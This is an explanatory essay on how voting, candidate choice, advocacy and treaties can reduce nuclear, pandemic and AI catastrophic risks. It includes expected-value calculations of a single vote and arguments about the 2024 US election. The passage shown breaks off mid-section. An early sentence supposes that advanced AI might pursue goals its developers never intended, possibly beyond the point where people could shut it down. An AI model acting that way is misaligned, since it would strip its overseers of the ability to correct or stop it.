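# Political engagement on existential risk: what voting, choosing candidates, advocacy and international agreements can change

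## Who decides on catastrophic risks, and where a citizen can act

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the research using much the same definition. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of many millions of deaths, whether or not humanity would recover. The probabilities of the two can differ greatly. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of about a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years and about a 1-in-1,000 chance of a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers. For most political purposes the wider category matters more, because a government has ample reason to prevent a war that kills billions even if the survivors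 would eventually rebuild.

A large nuclear war would kill many millions of people outright, and smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to starve billions more, though researchers dispute how severe that effect would be. Natural pandemics have killed tens of millions, and an engineered pathogen might spread as widely as covid-19 while killing a far larger share of the people it infected. Advanced AI systems might pursue goals their developers never intended, possibly when people could no longer shut them down.

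Citizens who want to lower these risks have fairly standard options. *Get Involved*, a page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers), suggests telling elected officials that security matters, writing to newspapers, donating, talking to friends and voting for leaders who take the subject seriously. The options worth pursuing depend on who makes the relevant decision, which varies by risk.

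### Who holds the decisions

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, the president may consult military leaders, then proves his identity with codes and transmits the order to officers, who carry it out. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule it. Officers are required to follow only legal orders, but doubts about an order's legality would be more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. If Russian missiles were on their way, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

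Arrangements vary among the other nuclear states. The French president can also order a strike alone, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*, while in Russia three officials have access to the codes and outsiders do not know whether all three must agree. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, contrasts countries led by a prime minister, such as Britain and India, which tend to expect a collective decision whatever the law allows, with presidential systems, which tend to leave the decision to one person.

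Citizens cannot intervene during those ten minutes. Beforehand, voters can help choose the president, though a single vote will very rarely decide the election, and they can press for different rules.

Legislatures control budgets and write laws. Members of Congress have introduced several bills to restrict a president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Budgets matter more for pandemics, because much of prevention consists of things a government has to buy, such as vaccine research, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring for new pathogens. Agencies then set the detailed rules, such as how a laboratory must contain a dangerous virus and what tests a product has to pass, and decide which experiments get public funds. Citizens can influence agencies mostly through public consultations and the politicians who appoint their heads.

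Private companies make most of the important decisions about AI, including what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. Shulman and Thornley worry that competition will push companies and countries into cutting corners. They also point to a "winner's curse". When several developers could each release a dangerous system and each judges the danger for itself, the one that underestimates it most is the most likely to go ahead. Voters do not choose the heads of these companies, so political pressure has to work through the law, or through what a company expects the law to become.

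### Why governments may spend too little on prevention

Reducing the risk of global catastrophe is a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country, whether or not that country contributed. Each country therefore has a reason to free-ride on the efforts of others. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford University, expected individual nations to underinvest for this reason.

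Prevention is also hard to see. When officials stop an outbreak early, nobody can identify the people they saved, whereas relief after a flood is on the news. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US disaster spending with election returns and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. Yet the paper estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

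Many political scientists took this to mean that voters do not want prevention, but when Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked 2,932 American adults directly in 2021, 69 per cent said they would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent said the reverse (*The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, 2024). Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also favoured prevention, and prevention still had more support than relief after respondents had read arguments for relief. The survey did not use a random sample, but real votes also suggest that voters support prevention, since ballot measures on it passed about as often as others.

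Both findings can be true, because Healy and Malhotra measured votes while Gilens and colleagues measured preferences, and a voter who favours prevention cannot reward a politician for spending she never hears about. Legislators also seem to underestimate their constituents' support for preparedness, according to work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. If this is the real obstacle, citizens who tell officials that they care about prevention give those officials information they lack. The findings are weak evidence about nuclear war or AI, though, because the surveys dealt with weather and disease, which most people have lived through.

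People who do not exist yet have more at stake in human survival than anyone now alive, but they cannot vote.

### The cost-benefit argument

Longtermists, people particularly concerned that humanity's long-run future goes well, often argue that the present generation should give great weight to the future. Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter of the collection *Essays on longtermism* (2025), think this is the wrong basis for public policy, because a government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have grounds to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and most citizens would not accept that. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on reducing risk than governments do now, even if it ignores future generations entirely.

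Their calculation is for the United States and covers a ten-year package of measures against nuclear, biological and AI risks:

1. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. With fewer than 9 billion alive, an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9.
2. They assume that the package lowers the probability of such an event over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 points, which across 330 million people comes to 181,500 lives saved in expectation.
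3. US agencies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, based on what people will pay for them. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million for each life saved in expectation, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
4. They treat the whole benefit as arriving at the end of the decade and discount it at 7 per cent a year. That leaves $646 billion.

They compare this with a cost of less than $400 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are alive today, so the benefit is roughly $517 billion even if nobody else is counted. Their itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, well over 90 per cent of it for biological risks. They allow at most about $10 billion each for nuclear risk and AI, so the total is little help in judging whether any particular AI or nuclear measure is good value.

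The weak point is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds, all consistent with what we know in 2025, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That is a judgement, and nobody has a way to measure it. On the cautious settings above, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so if the true reduction were half what they assume, costs would exceed benefits. Under their preferred assumptions (a 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life, a 3 per cent discount rate), benefits are more than 20 times costs, which leaves much more room for error.

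The estimate for the pandemic measures is better supported because it can start from history instead of a forecast of something unprecedented. Covid-19 cost the United States around $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year.

Shulman and Thornley give two reasons why a democracy would accept such a policy. The first is that cost-benefit analysis rests largely on what citizens will themselves pay, so it rarely requires much more of them than is in their own interest. The second is that the method is familiar, since presidents since Reagan have required agencies to use it for major regulations and courts have struck down rules that ignored it. They concede that most people find a global catastrophe hard to imagine, and that anyone who works to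 prevent one bears a large share of the burden for a tiny share of the benefit. They expect altruistic citizens to put the subject on the political agenda anyway, and think such people have a good chance of succeeding. That expectation is much less well supported than their calculations, which may persuade an official who must apply a spending test but not a voter or a senator.

### From a citizen's act to a lower risk

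A citizen's action lowers a risk through several steps. An official decides differently because of it, the decision becomes policy, the people under that policy comply, and the risk falls. Any of these steps can fail.

- **From act to decision.** Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, cites polling in which 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons. Few members of Congress have signed on to the bills that would limit it, and she thinks them unlikely to advance.
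- **From decision to policy.** In June 2026 both houses of Congress voted to order US troops out of the war with Iran, by 215 to 208 and 50 to 48. The resolution lacked the force of law and the war went on, as The Steady State and Curlee (2026), in *Hold Fast*, recount.
- **From policy to compliance.** A laboratory can neglect a safety rule, and a company can meet the letter of a testing law while missing its point.
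- **From compliance to risk.** People may obey a rule that does not help. Some analysts want the United States to give up the option of launching its missiles on warning of an attack, because a false alarm could start a war. Others reply that the option strengthens deterrence and that presidents are free to wait. If the second group is right, a successful campaign against prompt launch would leave the world no safer, and perhaps less safe.

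An act lowers the risk only if all four steps hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each step had an even chance, the act would lower the risk one time in sixteen. That can still be worthwhile when billions of lives are at stake. But a large petition, or even a new law, is evidence only about the early steps.

### How a treaty comes to bind

Some measures cost more than any one country would gain from them. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that lowers global risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worth it for a group of countries that split the bill. Small countries face this problem even with much less expensive programmes. By the same arithmetic, that reduction would be worth only about $20 billion to a country of 10 million people as rich per person as the United States.

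Countries that want to share a burden or accept a common limit can write a treaty. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, negotiators first agree on a text and adopt it, which at an international conference normally takes a two-thirds vote. Governments then sign. If the treaty requires ratification, it is ratification rather than signature that binds a state to the terms, though a state that has signed must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The time between signing and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. This is usually citizens' best opportunity to influence the decision, because their own legislators may have a vote.

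In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must vote for a resolution of ratification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If all 100 senators are present, 34 can block a treaty. A successful vote only gives the Senate's consent, sometimes with conditions. Arthur Rynearson stresses in an interview published by the U.S. Senate that the president may still decline to ratify.

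A treaty with many parties usually enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it, and some treaties also require particular states to be among them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has such a requirement and is still not in force. A treaty in force binds only the states that consented to it. The parties verify one another's compliance through inspections, monitoring or exchanges of data. A treaty can lack verification, and even a well-verified one may only commit its members to what they meant to do anyway. Many international texts never become binding treaties, and governments often choose the title "declaration" because they do not intend to bind themselves.

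### What would have happened anyway

Three questions can test whether an election, a protest or a treaty succeeded: what did people ask for, what did they get, and what would probably have happened without them? The difference between the last two is the counterfactual effect. Campaigners tend to overlook the third question and count a success whenever a government does what they wanted. Nobody can observe the counterfactual effect directly, so the best available evidence is usually a comparison, either with similar places where nobody campaigned or with what officials had already said they would do.

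The Nuclear Threat Initiative's record shows why the third question matters. In 2020 it sent the incoming Biden administration a list of recommendations. Shulman and Thornley note that the administration took up several, including an extension of New START, a treaty that capped US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and a joint statement by five nuclear powers that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". This looks like a clear success on the first two questions, but Biden had said during the 2020 campaign that he would pursue the New START extension, so he would very probably have done it without the advice. The joint statement is harder to judge, because five governments had to agree to it and outsiders know little about why each one did.

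## What one vote is worth when a president can start a nuclear war

The US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, including using them first. The United States has never promised not to use them first, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the only legal obstacle to doing so is the law of armed conflict.

Most of what a president wants to do has to get past Congress, the courts or an agency, so it is often hard to tell how much difference the choice of president makes. A president can order a nuclear launch without approval from any of them, which makes a presidential election an unusually clear test of what a single vote can do about a catastrophic risk.

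A vote is decisive if the election would have had a different result without it. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For a vote, this is the chance that it is decisive multiplied by how much better things would go under the better candidate. The chance is tiny and the difference may be enormous, so a bad estimate of either can make the result badly wrong.

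### The chance of deciding the election

In the simplest model, every other voter chooses by flipping a fair coin. With four other voters, six of the sixteen possible outcomes are two-two splits, so the fifth voter breaks a tie 37.5 per cent of the time. Metcalf, in *Ethics and the Expected Consequences of Voting*, puts the chance of a tie at about 8 per cent with 100 other voters and about 1 per cent with 10,000. For a large even number of other voters n, the chance is close to √(2/(πn)), so it is inversely proportional to the square root of n. With 120 million voters it would be about 1 in 14,000.

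That is far too high, and a small change to the model makes it absurdly low. If each coin favours one candidate 50.5 per cent of the time, the chance of a tie in an election the size of 2004's drops to about 1 in 10^2659, roughly what the philosopher Jason Brennan calculated in 2011. Both figures are wrong because the model treats voters as independent. Millions of independent coins average out almost perfectly, so the modelled result should land within about 0.01 percentage points of whatever average the modeller puts in. Real voters hear the same news and live in the same economy, and polls miss by several points. Under the model, a candidate with an expected 49.5 per cent of the vote also has no realistic chance of winning, though such candidates win regularly. Large elections do sometimes come down to one vote. In 1985 control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which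 had almost 2.5 million voters, depended on a tie in a single province.

*Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) started instead from election forecasts, which already include an estimate of how wrong the polls might be. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) applied the approach to the 2008 presidential election. Americans choose a president through the electoral college, where nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state. A voter can therefore decide the election only if her state is tied and the winner needs its electoral votes.

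The paper used 10,000 simulated elections from a forecast made eleven days before the vote. For each state, it calculated the share of simulations in which the state's electoral votes would be necessary to win. In those simulations, it used the average and spread of the state's margin to estimate the chance of an exact tie, then multiplied the two probabilities. New Hampshire had less than a 1 per cent chance of being necessary, but a 1 in 70,000 chance of a tie if it was. California, with far more electoral votes, had an 18 per cent chance of being necessary, but only a 1 in 100 million chance of a tie if it was.

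The chance that one vote would decide the election was about 1 in 10 million in New Hampshire, New Mexico, Virginia and Colorado. It was 1 in 60 million for the average American voter and closer to 1 in a billion in New York, California and Texas.

Estimates for other years have been higher. Using a forecast by Kremp, Gelman (2016) estimated the chance of one vote deciding the election at 1 in 1 million in New Hampshire and Colorado, 1 in 2 million in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and 1 in 3 million in Michigan and Florida. In *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (2024), Neyman used Nate Silver's forecast from that summer, in which one extra percentage point in Pennsylvania, or about 68,000 votes, raised Kamala Harris's chance of winning the presidency by about 2 points. Each vote therefore raised her chance by about 1 in 3.4 million, and the same arithmetic holds for a vote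 for Donald Trump. For a typical swing-state vote, Neyman got 1 in 6 million. A week before the election, the Pennsylvania estimate had risen to about 1 in 1 million because the race was still close and had less time to change.

In safe states, the chance that one vote decides the election is zero for practical purposes, and estimates of it depend almost entirely on which probability curve the statistician chooses. Gelman, Silver and Edlin used a curve that allows for unexpected shocks and found a chance of about 2 in a trillion for the District of Columbia. A standard bell curve would have given 5 in 10^85. Changing the curve made little difference to the estimate for Ohio. Gelman calls figures around 1 in a billion speculative and those around 1 in a million "pretty solid", which seems right.

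### A lower bound that needs no polls

Readers who distrust election forecasts can use a short proof by Toby Ord, which Gelman's *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* discusses. It covers a simple majority vote between two candidates and makes one substantive assumption, that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. This means that results get less likely the further they are on either side of the most likely one.

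Let n be the number of other voters, for simplicity an even number, and let p be the underdog's chance of winning.

1. The peak can be on only one side of the 50-50 point. On the other side, the probability never falls as one moves from a landslide towards a tie.
2. That side holds a total probability of either p or 1 − p. Since p is the smaller, it holds at least p.
3. There are n/2 possible results on that side, and a tie is at least as likely as any of them. So it is at least as likely as their average, p ÷ (n/2).

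The chance of a decisive vote is therefore at least 2p/n. This lower bound is 1/n in an even race, 1/(5n) if the underdog has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and 1/(50n) if the underdog has a 1 per cent chance.

Gelman correctly points out that 1/n cannot be a minimum for California, where a tie is far less likely than 1 in 20 million, but the formula already allows for this because the underdog has almost no chance there. The electoral college is a bigger limitation. As *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (200 Proof Liberals, 2020) points out, a voter can decide her state without changing who becomes president. The bound still applies to the chance of a tie within a state. About 6.9 million Pennsylvanians voted for Harris or Trump in 2024 in what forecasters saw as an even race, so the chance of a tie there was at least 1 in 6.9 million. If Pennsylvania then had a 30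 per cent chance of settling the election, the combined chance is about 1 in 23 million. The forecasts gave a chance several times higher, as expected, because the bound assumes the worst case throughout.

In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, Barnett independently found a similar proof and used it to argue that voting is often worth the trouble. He assumes that the underdog has more than a 10 per cent chance of winning, and that if she wins, her margin will probably be under ten points. She therefore has more than a 5 per cent chance of getting between 50 and 55 per cent of the vote. With n voters, there are n/20 possible results in that range, and a tie is the most likely of them, so the chance of a tie is at least 1/n.

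The rest of the case is utilitarian, which means it judges an act by how much it adds to everyone's well-being. If the better candidate would benefit n people by some average amount, the total benefit is n times that amount. Multiplying by a 1/n chance of deciding the election cancels the n, so a vote is worth roughly what the better candidate is worth to one average person, however large the country. Barnett halves this because a tie might have gone the right way without the extra vote. Brennan had supposed that one candidate was worth $33 billion more to the country than her rival, and his coin-flip model valued a vote at a fraction of a cent with more than 2,600 zeros after the decimal point. With a chance of 1/n, 122 million voters and Barnett's halving, the vote is worth about $135.

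*The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker* (2023), a reply to Barnett, agrees that philosophers dismissed this kind of argument too hastily but doubts that it applies to as many real elections as he suggests. That doubt is justified for US presidential elections, since most Americans live in uncompetitive states.

### The nuclear example

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, works through a nuclear case in 80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* Suppose the chance of a nuclear war over a four-year term is 1 in 1,000 under one candidate and 1 in 500 under the other. The safer candidate then lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000. An all-out war would kill around 80 per cent of the US population, or 264 million of about 330 million people. Suppose also that each of them would pay $1 million to avoid dying that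 way. For a voter with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, the value of a vote for the safer candidate is:

1/10,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 264,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $26,400

The page rounds this to $25,000. The figure includes only Americans alive today, so deaths abroad and the loss of future generations would add to it. Nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. The voter's own share is less than a hundredth of a cent, so the argument gives her no reason to vote if she cares only about herself.

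Since the inputs are simply multiplied together, the result moves in proportion to each of them. The table changes one at a time.

| Input changed | Value of the vote |
|---|---|
| None | $26,400 |
| Chance of deciding: 1 in 1 million (New Hampshire, 2016) | $264,000 |
| Chance of deciding: 1 in 60 million (average voter, 2008) | $4,400 |
| Chance of deciding: 1 in 1 billion (roughly Texas, 2008) | $264 |
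| Difference in war risk: 1 in 10,000 | $2,640 |
| Share of Americans killed: 10 per cent | $3,300 |
| Value of each life: $7 million | $184,800 |

The $7 million is about what the US government will spend to save a life, so $1 million is cautious. The Texas figure is not very reliable, for the reason given above. 80,000 Hours cites a model in which a Californian's chance of deciding the election was 1 in 100 trillion, which would make the vote worth about a quarter of a cent.

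The two war risks are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for any pair of candidates, and 80,000 Hours says only that nuclear security specialists might give numbers like these. Their general level is in line with other guesses, such as Ord's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war in a century, which is about 1 in 500 for an average four-year term. But the calculation uses only the difference between the candidates' risks, and the example makes the large assumption that choosing one president over another can halve the risk. Much of the risk comes from decisions in Moscow or Beijing, or from accidents, and a US president has only partial influence over these.

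A voter also cannot choose a candidate's nuclear policy without the rest of their policies. 80,000 Hours notes that George W. Bush started the Iraq War but greatly expanded US spending on HIV drugs for poor countries, which probably prevented several million deaths. The candidate who is safer on nuclear weapons might do more harm elsewhere, and the $26,400 figure does not include that harm.

### Recounts, courts and fraud

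If a presidential election came down to one vote, the result would be fought over in court, as it was in Florida in 2000. So it can seem that a single vote never decides anything.

This objection fails because a vote can still change a candidate's chance of winning in court. Suppose every result within 1,000 votes goes to court, and a candidate's chance of winning there rises steadily from zero when she is 1,000 votes behind to certainty when she is 1,000 ahead. One more vote no longer settles the election, but anywhere in that range it adds 1 in 2,000 to her chances. The result is about 2,000 times as likely to fall in that range as on any particular margin. These two effects cancel, so the vote is worth the same as it would be if courts played no part. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, each vote made the fight after election day a little easier or harder to win. Norm Coleman led by 215 votes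 after the first count, and Al Franken won by 312 after a recount and months in court.

Fraud is a better objection. Daniel Lakeland, commenting on Gelman's 2016 figures, argued that hackers or corrupt officials would push very close results away from a tie, and that such interference is much more likely than a tie. Gelman replied that the second point is irrelevant, because if the chance of interference is 1 in 1,000, a 1 in 1 million chance of casting a decisive vote falls only to 0.999 in a million. He allowed that interference might be more common in close elections, and guessed that this could lower the chance to 0.9 in a million. Interference would have to be nearly certain in close elections to change the conclusion.

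### When half the electorate disagrees

A vote is most likely to be decisive when the public is evenly split, so about half of the other voters are wrong about which candidate is better. Someone who takes this as evidence about her own judgement should be less sure of it. A vote for the wrong candidate does as much harm as a vote for the right one does good, so if q is her chance of being right, the value of her vote has to be multiplied by q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. At 75 per cent confidence, this halves the value to $13,200 in the nuclear example. At 60 per cent the value is $5,280, and at 50 per cent it is zero.

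80,000 Hours thinks a careful voter can justifiably be fairly confident about which candidate is better for the world, because many other voters know little about politics or aren't trying to answer that question. In one survey before the 2014 US elections, only 38 per cent of respondents knew that Republicans controlled the House of Representatives. Many people also vote from habit or for what suits their own family.

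This reply is weaker for nuclear risk than for most subjects. Knowing which party runs the House does little to help a voter judge whether a hard line towards Russia will deter a war or provoke one, and well-informed people disagree about that. The political scientist Diana Mutz also found that the people most active in politics tend to be the least able to explain the other side's views, which should worry anyone whose confidence comes from following politics closely. Metcalf compares an ignorant voter to a factory visitor who finds a big red button with no label and should leave it alone. A voter who can't tell which candidate is safer gets no value from the nuclear argument.

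### The cost of an informed vote

Casting a ballot takes about an hour. The philosopher Chris Freiman, quoted by Econlib, says that voting well takes longer because voters have to prepare, just as students have to study for an exam. 80,000 Hours agrees, and estimates that someone who had to do a week's reading first would spend 10 to 100 times as long on voting.

Jason Brennan, of Georgetown University, goes further and advises people to work on election day and donate what they earn, which he says would do thousands of times more good than voting. To compare the two, 80,000 Hours supposes for the sake of argument that a dollar given to the best charity does as much good as $100 given to one's fellow citizens. A worker who donates a day's pay of $200 then does $20,000 worth of good. A swing-state vote in the nuclear example does $26,400 worth, and the voter can usually still go to work. Brennan's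 claim can therefore be true only if the candidates differ much less than the example supposes, or if the voter lives in a safe state.

For people who do not already follow politics, though, his advice looks sound. At 75 per cent confidence the vote is worth $13,200, the same as a donation of $132. Hardly anyone should spend a week's work on that if they could earn and give away more in the same time. Valuing each life at $7 million raises the equivalent donation to $924, which would make the decision harder. The argument is strongest for a swing-state voter who reads the news anyway, because voting then takes little more than an hour at the polling station.

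### Tiny probabilities and guessed risks

In the nuclear example, the chance that the vote prevents a war is 1 in 10 million multiplied by 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10 billion. Some people think a chance this small should count for less than its size suggests, or for nothing at all. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), a set of course notes, warns that when the stakes are extreme, even a minuscule probability dominates the calculation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this problem Pascal's mugging. In his example, an unarmed mugger promises the victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet, and can always make the promise big enough to outweigh the victim's doubts.

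Voting differs from Pascal's mugging because the chance of a decisive vote can be estimated from polls and past elections, whereas no evidence supports the mugger's promise. Voters also act in large numbers. Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated that 1,000 extra votes in New Mexico in 2008 had a 1 in 6,000 chance of changing the president. If each of those 1,000 people treated her own chance as zero, together they would give up a chance that none of them would call negligible. Someone could still discount small probabilities on principle, but she would have to explain why the discount applies to each voter separately.

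Guesswork about the candidates is a harder objection to answer. Effective altruists try to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA*, a Bleeding Heart Libertarians post, argues that they insist on careful measurement when they choose a charity but often make up the difference in value between two candidates. This criticism applies to the nuclear example, whose figures 80,000 Hours openly describes as rough.

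Without a precise estimate of how much the candidates differ in war risk, a voter can still work out the smallest difference that would make voting worthwhile. If she values the hour at $30 and keeps the other inputs, this break-even difference is about 1 in 900,000 over four years. If she also needs a 40-hour week to inform herself, it is about 1 in 22,000. Many people would be comfortable saying that two particular candidates differ by more than that, but they still need to know which one is safer, which can't be worked out from the break-even figure.

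### Votes that move parties

A vote may also do some good without deciding the winner. Parties look at who turned out and how large the margin was, then adjust their positions and their choice of candidates. 80,000 Hours argues that if turnout among young Americans rose from 42 per cent to the 70 per cent typical of seniors, any party that failed to court them would soon become irrelevant. In this model, each vote has a good chance of moving the parties very slightly, rather than a tiny chance of changing the president. 80,000 Hours expects a vote's overall value to be about the same either way, but offers no calculation.

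If that is right, voters in safe states have a reason to turn out after all. Gelman recommended in 2016 that they vote for president because the national popular vote affects how strong a mandate the winner appears to have. One more vote might tip the rounded result from 50-50 to 51-49.

The mechanism seems weak for nuclear risk in particular. A ballot does not record why someone voted, so a party cannot distinguish a vote about launch authority from a vote about taxes. A party's platform also has little influence on a president with a few minutes to decide whether to launch. Pressure on the parties could do more for the bills in Congress that would restrict first use, but only if legislators thought they might lose votes over the issue, which voters would have to tell them directly.

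## Choosing the safer candidate: the 2024 US presidential election

A vote lowers a risk only if it is for the safer candidate, and in 2024 people who feared the same catastrophes disagreed about who that was. Some thought a nuclear war, a pandemic or an AI disaster was less likely under Kamala Harris, the Democratic vice-president, while others thought so of Donald Trump, the Republican former president. Both camps published their reasons before the election, and almost two years of Trump's second term now allow a rough check of those reasons.

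### What a voter has to estimate

A president can order a nuclear launch and can sign or revoke executive orders, which direct federal agencies without a vote in Congress. New laws and most spending need Congress's approval, so voters can rely much more on a candidate's pledge to revoke an order than on a pledge to pass a law.

Voters had more evidence of how Trump would govern, because he had already been president for four years. Harris had been a prosecutor, a senator and vice-president, and voters had to guess how closely she would follow Joe Biden.

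The candidates made few stated commitments on AI or nuclear weapons. No candidate had mentioned AI in a general-election presidential debate until September 2024, according to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI*. On nuclear weapons, the Arms Control Association, a US group that favours arms-control treaties, saw virtually no indication that either candidate had a plan.

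Candidates keep more of their promises than their reputation suggests. *Measuring How Political Parties Keep Their Promises* (Pétry and Collette, 2009) reviewed earlier studies from North America and Europe and found that parties kept 67 per cent of their promises on average. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed, Naurin and colleagues, 2017) checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries, including the United States, and found that parties that governed alone kept the most. But these studies count easy and hard pledges equally, and they don't cover decisions that nobody discussed during the campaign.

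Appointees make many of those decisions. Before the election, voters can only guess at them from a candidate's allies and donors.

Who leads a country may matter less in a democracy than in an autocracy. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken compared economic growth before and after the deaths of 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raised annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect was strong in autocracies, but they found no clear effect in democracies. Their *Hit or Miss?* (2009) compared 59 assassinations of leaders with failed attempts. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt, while the deaths of democratic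 leaders had no such effect.

Both results suggest that leaders matter most where few people can stop them. A US president is constrained on the economy, as other democratic leaders are, but almost unconstrained in deciding to launch nuclear weapons. The findings for autocracies may therefore be the better guide to that decision, though neither study measured anything like it.

### Voting on a single issue

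A single-issue voter picks whichever candidate is better on one issue and ignores the rest. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Donald Trump Jr. came close to recommending this in *Negotiate with Moscow to end the Ukraine war and prevent nuclear devastation*, published in The Hill in September 2024. They wrote that avoiding nuclear war with Russia was more important than any other issue in US politics.

Voting on a single issue makes sense if one risk is much larger than everything else, and it leaves voters with much less to research. Politicians also pay attention to voters who will switch sides over one issue. Bouton, Conconi, Pino and colleagues (2021), in *The Tyranny of the Single-Minded*, studied US senators' votes on guns, the environment and abortion. As re-election approached, Democrats became more likely to vote with gun owners and Republicans more likely to vote with environmentalists.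 Retiring senators did not change how they voted.

A large issue can still be a poor basis for a choice if the voter can't tell which candidate is better on it. In the nuclear example from the previous section, the safer candidate is worth 1/1,000 × 264 million × $1 million, or $264 billion, to the country. Suppose the other candidate would do $50 billion more good on everything else. A voter who is certain which candidate is safer should still choose that candidate. At 60 per cent confidence, the expected nuclear advantage shrinks to a fifth, or $52.8 billion, and the two candidates are nearly equal. If the candidates differ by only 1 in 10,000 in war risk, the other issues matter more even for a voter who is certain.

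Other issues also affect existential risk. Trade disputes affect relations with China, and public trust in health officials affects how a country copes with a pandemic. A voter who looks only at a candidate's statements about nuclear weapons or AI will miss these effects.

Advocacy groups have a further reason to be cautious about endorsing a candidate, because they have to deal with whoever wins. The Council for a Livable World, which the physicist Leo Szilard founded to reduce nuclear danger, first endorsed a presidential candidate after 58 years, when it backed Biden in 2020. The day after the 2024 election, the Council said it was eager to work with Trump's administration.

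### The arguments about AI

The case for Harris started with the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, which told AI companies to test their systems for safety and share the results with the government before release. Harris had announced the order around the time of the first global AI safety summit, in Britain. According to Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, she said that voluntary commitments were not enough and called for legislation. Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024) noted that her idea of safety also covered harms such as disinformation and unfair algorithms, which a voter worried mainly about extinction might see as a distraction.

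Harris's supporters also cited her temperament. The columnist Thomas Friedman, in the Oman Observer's *A Harris presidency Is the only way to stay ahead of AI* (2024), expected AI with human-level general intelligence within four years and wanted a president who could assemble a global coalition to govern it. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, an AI podcast, interviewed two people who made the case for Trump, but said he would still vote for Harris because he thought the arrival of such AI called for stable leadership and a less adversarial relationship with China.

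One of those two guests was Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump* sets out his argument. Hammond also thought that the next president might be in office when superintelligence arrived. He expected a Democratic administration to answer to interest groups such as teachers' unions, and a Republican one to act on broad principles. Few organised groups campaign against a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, so a party that acts on principle might respond to it sooner. His model was Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's programme, which produced covid-19 vaccines in under a year. Hammond had also sat on the AI committee of Project 2025, an effort led by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to draw up plans for a Republican administration. He reported that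 the committee's members took the risks of advanced AI seriously.

Smith (2025), in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, found that Trump barely mentioned AI in the campaign. In his longest discussion of it, Trump worried that a faked video could start a nuclear war, but concluded that the United States had to lead China in AI. His first administration had told agencies not to hold AI to an impossibly high standard (Reason, 2025). The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

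### The arguments about nuclear war

Trump campaigned on the danger of a third world war. In *Is Trump a Peacenik?*, Wright (2024) reported his claim that Biden and Harris were leading the country towards one and that he would prevent it. Kennedy and Trump Jr. supported this claim by warning against letting Ukraine fire Western long-range missiles deep into Russia, which the Biden administration was considering. Supporters of the idea pointed out that Russia had not retaliated against NATO when earlier limits were lifted. Kennedy and Trump Jr. replied that Russia had shown restraint and might not do so next time. They wanted direct talks with Moscow.

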